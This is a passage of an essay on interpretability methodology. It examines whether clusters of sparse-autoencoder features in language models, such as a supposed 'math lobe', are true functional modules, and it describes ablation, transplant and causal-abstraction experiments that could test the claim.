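| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb transformation | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The country components look specific, at least among these tasks, but the verb components don't, because ablating them harmed performance on translating ordinary words as much as on other questions about verbs. The researchers report no comparison with random features of similar number and activity, so part of this damage could come from disrupting the model in general. This comparison matters less for the steering results, since amplifying random features would be very unlikely to make a model output "Abuja".

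*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) provides an example of the missing comparison. The researchers chose sets of features that seemed to help a model learn a task from examples in the prompt, and ablated each set together. In one case, ablating nine features lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine others that fired about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average. The chosen features were not a co-firing cluster, but the result shows that a small set can affect accuracy far more than its activity would suggest.

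### Why the result doesn't extend to a lobe

When Li and colleagues requested two lobes, each contained about 8,000 features. In Deng and colleagues' plots for the verb "hide", even the largest components have little more than a hundred features, which can come from many layers. Each component concerns one country or one relation, whereas a lobe covers every subject that appears in mathematical documents and code.

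The China component may represent little more than the word "China". Eight of the ten country components start in the model's first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the name. A component that merely carried the name forward would produce the effects seen in the experiment, because replacing it with Nigeria's would be much like changing the word in the question. It would then control the answer, but it would not be a part of the model that does geography.

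Deng and colleagues also removed the most common features before forming the components. In preliminary experiments, ablating common features made the model write incoherent text. A lobe includes both common and rare features, so ablating a whole lobe could impair the model's mathematics just by making its text incoherent.

### Earlier tests on image classifiers

Before anyone reported lobes, Hod, Filan and colleagues (*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, 2021) clustered the neurons in networks that recognise handwritten digits, small pictures and photographs. They used spectral clustering, based on either the weights between neurons or the correlations between their activations. They then split each cluster by layer, disabled one piece at a time, and compared the damage with that from disabling 19 random sets of neurons of the same size in the same layer.

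Let x be the accuracy lost when a piece is disabled, and μ the average loss for the random sets. For each piece, the researchers calculated

effect = 2x / (x + μ)

and averaged it over all the pieces in a network. The result is above 1 if a typical piece matters more than a random set. For the clusters based on activations, which are the closest to lobes, it was below 1 in 7 of the 10 combinations of network and method. Yet the networks also had more highly important pieces than chance would produce. In other words, clustering found some groups that mattered a great deal, among many that mattered no more than random neurons.

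The important clusters did not specialise in recognising particular things. Disabling a cluster dedicated to cats, for example, should harm the recognition of cats much more than that of trucks. Hod and colleagues measured the gap between the most and least affected classes, and on average it was smaller for the clusters than for random sets.

They also generated images designed to excite a whole piece at once. In the network for small pictures, such images excited the activation-based pieces roughly twice as strongly as random sets. But disabling a typical piece did slightly less damage than disabling a random set. The neurons in these pieces responded to similar inputs but were not especially important as a group. The same could be true of a lobe, since its features also respond to similar inputs.

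### Groups chosen by activity on mathematics and code

*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to producing a lobe map. It divided the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models into 5 to 20 modules, so that the neurons in each module were unusually active on the same texts. A language model summarised the texts that activated each module most, which gave names such as "Mathematics", "Algorithmic Programming" and "Writing". With 15 modules in the largest model, a simple classifier could identify a text's category from the modules' activity 82% of the time. None of the main experiments disabled a module, so the names describe what the neurons respond to.

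Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, also chose neurons by their activity, but then disabled them. They studied three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, they measured what share of each neuron's activity occurred on questions from each of four areas: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. An equal division would give each area 25%. None of the 939,008 neurons had more than 60% of its activity in a single area, although a classifier could tell the areas apart with over 85% accuracy.

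For each area, Armstrong and colleagues zeroed the 2% of neurons that most favoured it, and subtracted the drop in accuracy from zeroing a random 2%. The remaining drop averaged 12 to 18 points in the area that the neurons favoured and 3 to 8 points in the others. They call this pattern flat and conclude that the models have no dedicated parts for academic subjects. The averages suggest some specialization, but zeroing the neurons for elementary science lowered accuracy in every area, and zeroing the quantitative neurons lowered accuracy in other areas about as much as in their own.

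The results were very different when they compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. Zeroing the neurons for one of these made the model much worse at predicting that kind of text and, on average, hardly affected the others. They then tested the models on 150 of the GSM8K school mathematics problems, which are written in English:

| Neurons set to zero | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
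|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 37.3% | 40.7% |
| Random | 36.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% |
| Favouring English | 37.3% | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Favouring code | 18.7% | 5.3% | 18.0% |

Zeroing the code neurons lowered scores by 16 to 24 points more than zeroing random neurons. Zeroing random neurons itself changed scores by 5 to 8 points, and raised them in one model, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But the drop is more than three standard errors in each model, and it is probably the best evidence so far that a large group of units chosen only by their activity is necessary for mathematics.

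This experiment is also the closest anyone has come to testing the code and math lobe, although it used neurons from every layer rather than features from a single layer. The result suggests that code and mathematics are linked by more than appearing in the same documents, since the researchers chose the neurons without using any mathematics problems. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, which chose neurons by their effect, supports this conclusion. It found that mathematics and code tasks shared many more neurons with each other than with tasks about the physical world.

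The link between code and GSM8K could still be notation. A model writes GSM8K solutions in symbols that are common in code, so removing the neurons that handle those symbols would spoil the solutions even if other neurons do the arithmetic. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' own explanation, which is that specialized neurons develop only where the training text uses different tokens, as it does for code and Chinese but not for biology and physics, whose questions use much the same English.

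### Groups chosen by their effect

Even among features for a single topic, how active a feature is can be a poor guide to how much it matters. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) looked for features that a Qwen2.5 model uses to reason about space. Ablating the most important ones lowered accuracy by 29% on questions about orientation and 14.5% on following spatial instructions, while ablating non-spatial features had a negligible effect. In one family of tasks, how often a feature fired had little relation to its importance.

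*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* avoids this problem by counting how often neurons contribute to the same prediction. For each of ten million prompts, the researchers estimated how much each neuron's activation contributed to the next token and listed the top five neurons in every layer. They linked neurons that appeared together in these lists much more often than expected by chance. A neuron that often fires on mathematical text without affecting the prediction would get no links.

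They tested the resulting groups, or communities, on another ten million prompts. A community passed on a prompt if zeroing it changed the prediction substantially and the prediction survived when they kept the community and zeroed nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers. At least one community passed in at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. The test is easier to pass because the attention heads and all the other layers stay intact.

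One community of eight neurons helps with addition. When a prompt mentions 43 active cases and ends with "40 at the border and", the intact model continues with "three", but it prefers "four" when the eight neurons are zeroed. Another community, of 42 neurons, helps with multiplication. Without it, the model completes "799 = 17 ×" with 43 instead of 47. The same 42 neurons help the model convert kilometres to miles.

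Neither the border report nor a distance in miles is mathematical text, so a map based on which neurons fire in the same documents might well separate these neurons from the ones that respond to equations. It would probably also combine communities that this method keeps apart, such as the 11 neurons for completing LaTeX commands and the 32 for closing parentheses. Other communities promote the vocabulary of a topic, such as football or abstract algebra.

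## What experiment would justify calling a cluster a math lobe?

Zeroing the neurons that favour code made three models much worse at school mathematics, but Armstrong and colleagues could not tell whether the models had lost the ability to calculate or to write symbols. An experiment on the code and math lobe would have to be designed to distinguish these possibilities, so the researcher has to decide what the lobe supposedly does before disabling any of it.

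### The claim and its rivals

A researcher could start with addition problems, which each have one right answer and are easy to vary. The features that Li and colleagues clustered are directions in the residual stream at one layer. They can represent two numbers or their sum, but any adding happens in the attention heads and MLPs between layers. A testable claim would therefore be that when a prompt calls for adding two whole numbers, in any format, the lobe's features carry the numbers or the sum to later layers, and the model's answer depends on them.

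At least four other explanations would also make the lobe active on mathematics. Its features might deal with numerals, whether or not there is anything to calculate. They might deal with notation, or with mathematics as a topic, or they might matter for anything difficult. The tasks should be ones on which these explanations disagree. In this table, "falls" means that performance should fall when the lobe is disabled:

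| Task | Calculation | Numerals | Notation | Topic | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "47 + 38 =" | falls | falls | falls | falls | falls |
| "She had forty-seven stamps and bought thirty-eight more, which made" | falls | – | – | – | falls |
| "The French Revolution began in the year" | – | falls | – | – | – |
| Closing the brackets of a chemical formula in LaTeX | – | – | falls | – | – |
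| "The man who proved Fermat's Last Theorem was Andrew" | – | – | – | falls | – |
| Saying which box holds a key after six moves | – | – | – | – | falls |

The plain sum can't distinguish the five explanations on its own, because under all of them the model should do worse on it. The stamps question distinguishes calculation from every other explanation except difficulty. The key-in-the-box question distinguishes calculation from difficulty, provided the intact model answers it correctly as often as the stamps question.

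Word problems also require two skills, working out which calculation to do and then doing it. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests them separately. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The researchers asked models for her pay in one version and only for the expression 12 × (50/60) in another. A third version replaced the numbers with x and y, and a fourth gave only the expression to calculate. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models were consistently better at writing the expression than at calculating it. Allowing such reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 59 points on the bare calculations but only 7 points on the version with letters. If disabling the lobe made a model worse at writing the expression, it would be wrong to describe the lost ability as calculation.

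### Separate data for each step

The experiment needs four separate sets of text: one to form the clusters, one to name them, one to choose settings such as ablation strength, and one used only for the final test. Separating them prevents double dipping, in which a cluster looks selective because it is tested on the same data used to pick it out. Naganna and colleagues, for example, ranked their arithmetic neurons on 100 prompts for each operation and format, and kept another 100 for the interventions. The final set should have new wording as well as new numbers.

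It also helps to write down the hypotheses, and what would count as failure, before collecting any data, as *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) recommends. For the math lobe, that could mean stating that the claim fails if performance on the stamps problem drops no more than performance on the chemical formula.

### Disabling the cluster

Let x be the residual stream on a test prompt, f the coefficients of the cluster's features there, f′ their coefficients on some other text, and D the decoder columns for those features. The researcher replaces x with

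x + s · D(f′ − f)

This changes only the cluster's contribution and preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. When s is 0, nothing changes, and when s is 1, the features take the values they had on the other text. Trying s at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would show whether the harm grows steadily or appears suddenly. It would also let the researcher compare two clusters at strengths that do equal damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text.

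The choice of the other text matters too. Using a different sum in the same format removes the cluster's information about these particular numbers but keeps its information about the notation, while using a recipe removes both. For a lobe of LaTeX features, swapping in another formula would do almost no harm, but swapping in a recipe could do a lot.

Each ablation needs a control that matches the cluster in size, activity, and how much it changes the residual stream, measured as the average squared length of D(f′ − f). *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used two such controls when comparing language model features with brain scans, a random set with the same number of features and a random set with the same total variance.

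The control features should match the cluster both in number and in how active they are on the test prompts. In the autoencoder that Li and colleagues used, about 41 of 16,000 features are active at a typical token, so a random set of 1,000 contains only two or three active ones. If 30 of the 1,000 features in a math cluster are active on a sum, disabling the cluster will disturb the model far more than disabling the random set, whatever the features do. If a lobe has thousands of features, including most of those active on mathematics, there may be no such control set. The researcher could then disable only part of the lobe, or compare disabling the whole lobe with moving the residual stream the same distance in random directions.

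### A worked example

Suppose that a researcher disables a math cluster and a dialogue cluster in turn, and that accuracy falls by these invented amounts, in percentage points:

| Cluster disabled | Mathematics test | Dialogue test |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 30 | 3 |
| Dialogue | 4 | 27 |

Disabling the math cluster costs 27 points more on mathematics than on dialogue, while disabling the dialogue cluster costs 23 points less. The difference between these differences is the interaction:

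(30 − 3) − (4 − 27) = 50

Any drop that an ablation causes equally on both tests cancels out of the interaction. If disabling the math cluster had lowered both scores by another 10 points, the interaction would still be 50. With 500 questions in each test, sampling error would be only about 3 points. Disabling each cluster also does the most harm to its own test, so this is the stronger kind of double dissociation.

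It is still not enough to establish that the math cluster matters for calculation. Here are three ways the remaining tests could turn out, all consistent with the first table:

| Points lost | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test, with the matched control disabled instead | 5 | 28 | 5 |
| Sums in words, with the math cluster disabled | 27 | 26 | 2 |
| LaTeX without mathematics, with the math cluster disabled | 3 | 4 | 35 |
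| Dates without calculation, with the math cluster disabled | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Equally hard puzzles, with the math cluster disabled | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Outcome A is consistent with the claim about calculation. In outcome B, disabling other features that are equally active on the mathematics test does almost as much harm, so the harm isn't specific to the cluster. In outcome C, the cluster handles notation, and the model fails the mathematics test because the test contains a lot of notation.

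*Math Neurosurgery* (Christ, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) reports a real result that resembles the first table. The researchers studied weights, rather than features, in five models. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the activations it receives, and took the highest-scoring weights for the GSM8K mathematics problems. They then dropped those that also scored highly for a test of reading or general knowledge. Setting the remaining weights to zero practically eliminated the models' ability to solve the problems. Reading and general-knowledge scores fell about as much as when the researchers zeroed the same number of random weights.

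This is good evidence that a model can lose school mathematics without losing everything else, but several rival explanations remain. The models had to write out their solutions to the mathematics problems, while the other two tests are multiple choice, so losing the ability to write a long solution would produce much the same results. The random weights matched the chosen ones in number but not in size or activity. The researchers also tried eight proportions of weights and reported the one that worked best. Another result supports their interpretation: multiplying the chosen weights by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the largest model, improved GSM8K performance by 4 to 17%, which is hard to explain as disruption. Scaling up random weights also helped some models, though less consistently.

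### Can the cluster carry a sum?

The researcher next tests whether the cluster is sufficient as well as necessary. At a single layer, keeping the cluster's activity and replacing everything else is the same as transplanting the cluster into another run. For example, the researcher could take the cluster's activity from "47 + 38 =" and everything else from "12 + 31 =". If the model answers 85, the cluster carried the information later layers needed. If it answers 43, the information about the numbers was outside the cluster.

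Naganna and colleagues' transplants worked well by this standard. Patching the shared neurons repaired over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication. But the team patched the last token of the prompt from layer 16 of 32 onwards, and in the same model a simple classifier could usually read the answer at that token from layer 19. The transplants may therefore have delivered a finished answer, which would show that the neurons carry the result but not that they help calculate it.

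Transplanting the cluster into a different operation would help show what it carries. If the researcher moves it from "47 + 38 =" into "52 − 16 =", at least three answers are possible. The model will answer 9 if the cluster carries only the two numbers, since later layers will subtract them. It will answer 85 if the cluster carries the sum, or the numbers together with the instruction to add. It will still answer 36 if the cluster carries none of these.

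Cheng and colleagues transplanted the operation instead of the numbers. In Llama 3 8B, they copied the activation at an early-middle layer from a problem whose solution is x − y into one that required 5 + 3, and the answer changed from 8 to 2. The choice of operation appeared around layers 13 and 14, the numbers reached the last token at layers 15 and 16, and the MLP at layer 18 contributed most to the calculation. If Gemma 2 2B also does addition in its later layers, the lobes at its layer 12 could contain the inputs to a sum but not the result.

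### Testing a stated operation

These transplants are examples of interchange interventions, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) use in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* to test whether a network follows a particular procedure. The researcher first writes the procedure as a small causal model, a set of named quantities with a rule for calculating each from the others. The researcher then looks for the parts of the network that might hold each quantity, makes the same swap in the causal model and in the network, and checks whether they give the same output.

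One example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third, and that a certain location holds the first sum. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. The researcher then replaces the activation at that location with the one from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be (4 + 5) + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 would support the hypothesis, but two similar hypotheses also predict 12. If the location held the sum of the last two numbers, the output would be 1 + (5 + 6), and if it held the sum of the first and third, the output would be (4 + 6) + 2. A run on 4, 7 and 5 would distinguish the three hypotheses, because they then predict 14, 13 and 11. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares these three possibilities in a version of GPT-2 Small trained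 to add three numbers, and also includes the cases where the layer has not added anything yet and where it has already added all three.

When the outputs match for every possible swap, the causal model is an abstraction of the network, which means it leaves out detail but correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Large models rarely match perfectly, so *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses a graded measure called interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network's output agrees with the causal model's. A score of 0.9 is weak evidence for the causal model unless the rival causal models score much lower on the same swaps.

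In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) show how much this kind of test can reveal. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents the months as a circle, which suggests that it finds the answer by moving around the circle. It could instead treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Both procedures give the same answer, but only the second involves the number 14.

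The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a few directions, usually 8 or 16 of the 4,096 dimensions, that hold the result. They then transplanted the activity along these directions from questions about months into ordinary sums. If the model used the first procedure, there would be no sum, such as 14, to transplant. But the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never output a month. Even when the model had named the wrong month, as for 20 months after October, the transplant produced the correct sum 63% of the time. So the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

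Liu and Chen found that distributed alignment search can exploit pathways that a model doesn't normally use. This is less of a worry here because the search ran on each task separately and was never rewarded for making transplants work between months and sums. But some of the steering experiments needed ten times the normal strength, so they are weaker evidence.

Feucht and colleagues also narrowed the addition down to 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of the neurons there. They chose these neurons because they write to the directions that hold the result. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86%.

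The neurons form groups that track the sum's remainder when divided by 2, 5, 10 and so on. Two of them respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and zeroing only those two shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, such as from one month to the next. A specific error like this is more informative than a lower score, because general damage would be unlikely to produce it. An equivalent test for a math lobe would be to disable the features that supposedly represent a carried digit and check whether the model answers 47 + 38 with 75 instead of 85.

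### Repeating the experiment

A researcher should then repeat all this with other autoencoders and models. They should check the cluster's effect on the model as well as whether a similar cluster reappears, since the effect could change even if the activity doesn't. Munigety found such a case in GPT-2 Small, with prompts like "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to". Some autoencoder features fire strongly when a particular name is the right answer. When Munigety reworded the prompts, these features fired only 10 to 20% less strongly, but the effect of ablating one, measured by the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, fell by about half.

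### Two recent frameworks

Munigety proposes a five-stage method for studying features, and Hu and colleagues set out five principles for inferring mechanisms, along with a preliminary one about measurement. The two overlap, but each asks for things that the other leaves out:

| What the researcher has to do | Hu and colleagues | Munigety |
|---|---|---|
| Write down hypotheses and criteria for failure in advance | – | Stage 1 |
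| Ask how far the result depends on the method of measurement | Principle 0 | Partly, in stage 2 |
| Treat the choice of unit, such as a feature or cluster, as a hypothesis | Principle 1 | – |
| Show that the model uses the information | Principle 2 | Stage 3 |
| State the operation and predict its effects on later quantities | Principle 3 | – |
| Work out how the parts depend on one another | Principle 4 | – |
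| Find out what stays the same in other conditions | Principle 5 | Stage 4 |
| Measure error rates in practical use | – | Stage 5 |

The most important difference is whether the experiment must test which operation the cluster performs. In Munigety's third stage, a candidate feature counts as a finding if intervening on it shifts the model's behaviour in the predicted direction. A cluster that handles notation could pass, since disabling it would lower mathematics scores as predicted. Hu and colleagues would also ask what the cluster does, which quantities should change after an intervention, and which should stay about the same. They would therefore require a test like the stamps problem and the swap that produces 14.

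Hu and colleagues don't intend their principles as a checklist. The researcher may need to revisit an earlier question after a later result. For example, if the numbers in a sum turned out to be spread over features from three lobes, the researcher should stop treating the lobe as the unit of analysis.

Munigety's method is more concrete, and running it end to end on GPT-2 Small took about twenty minutes of computing. The results show why the third stage is necessary. The model was still right on 98% of prompts when 15 of the name features were ablated together. However, the ten most selective features each respond to a different name, so any one prompt probably lost only one or two relevant features. Features that distinguished more sharply between the roles of a name tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56, but with only ten features, chance alone would produce a correlation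 at least this strong about 9% of the time.

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) make a smaller demand, that any paper making a causal claim list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what would follow if they were false. For a math lobe, the assumptions would include that the autoencoder recovers directions the model uses, and that the ablation activates no dormant pathways. Lin and Liu audited ten well-known interpretability papers and found none with a section on such assumptions. They report the same for 30 papers, but their coders saw only the titles, abstracts and publication details of these, so that result can't show whether the full papers have such a section.

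### Which results permit which claims

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* makes a similar match between evidence and claims for common methods. An ablation, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues, supports a claim about what that ablation does on the prompts tested, but not that the researcher has found the only mechanism. Applied to the math lobe, the results permit these claims at most:

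| Result | Strongest claim it permits |
|---|---|
| The features fire in the same passages more often than chance | They co-occur |
| They still do so after accounting for shared topics | They have something in common beyond the topic |
| The cluster's activity identifies mathematics in new text | It is a usable sign of mathematics in text of that kind |
| Disabling the cluster lowers mathematics scores | The model's score depends on something that the ablation changed |
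| Matched controls do much less harm, and dialogue survives | These features matter more for the mathematics test than for dialogue |
| Sums in words suffer, while notation, dates, topic and equally hard puzzles don't | The model needs the cluster to calculate the sums tested |
| Transplanting the cluster transfers the answer | The cluster carries enough information to determine the answer, given the rest of the model |
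| Swaps produce the outputs that addition predicts and its rivals don't | The cluster holds a stated quantity in the model's procedure for adding |
| All of this recurs with other autoencoders and models | The claim extends to those autoencoders and models |

Even the last two rows concern only addition. Calling the cluster a math lobe would require similar results for other operations, and perhaps for algebra or proofs. If each operation depended on different features, the cluster would be a collection of separate groups of features that happen to be active in the same documents.

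### Is this standard too strict?

Very few clusters will ever go through all these tests, and many uses don't require them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes a movement called pragmatic interpretability, whose supporters judge methods by measurable usefulness instead of by whether they explain the model. For example, if a cluster's activity reliably shows that a conversation has turned to mathematics, someone sorting conversations by subject doesn't need to know whether the model uses the cluster to calculate.

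Munigety's results support this objection. All ten features perfectly separated the two groups of test prompts when used to monitor which name the model was about to write, even after the rewording that halved the effect of ablating them. A part can therefore be an excellent indicator of an outcome while contributing little to it, as hemoglobin A1C is for diabetes.

Monitoring has its own requirements. In Munigety's main test, the comparison prompts didn't contain the name at all, so a feature that merely recognised the name would also have scored perfectly. Munigety also estimates that such a monitor could cut the cost of a customer service system's mistakes by 99%. This estimate treats recognising a name as recognising a mistake, but GPT-2 Small made no mistakes on the original prompts. Someone who wants to monitor a model for mathematics should test the cluster on code, chemistry and invoices,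 and count false alarms on text where mathematics is as common as it is in real use. A monitor for calculation would also have to work when the model adds without any mathematical text in its input, as it does with months.

For exploratory work, the full experiment would be a waste of effort, since most clusters will prove uninteresting. The sensible first tests are those that take the least work and are most likely to prove the idea wrong. Measuring the lobe's activity on sums written in words and on LaTeX without mathematics requires no ablation and could rule out a good deal in an afternoon. Until someone has done more, a name such as "the cluster most active on code and mathematics" would be as useful as "math lobe" for navigating the map.
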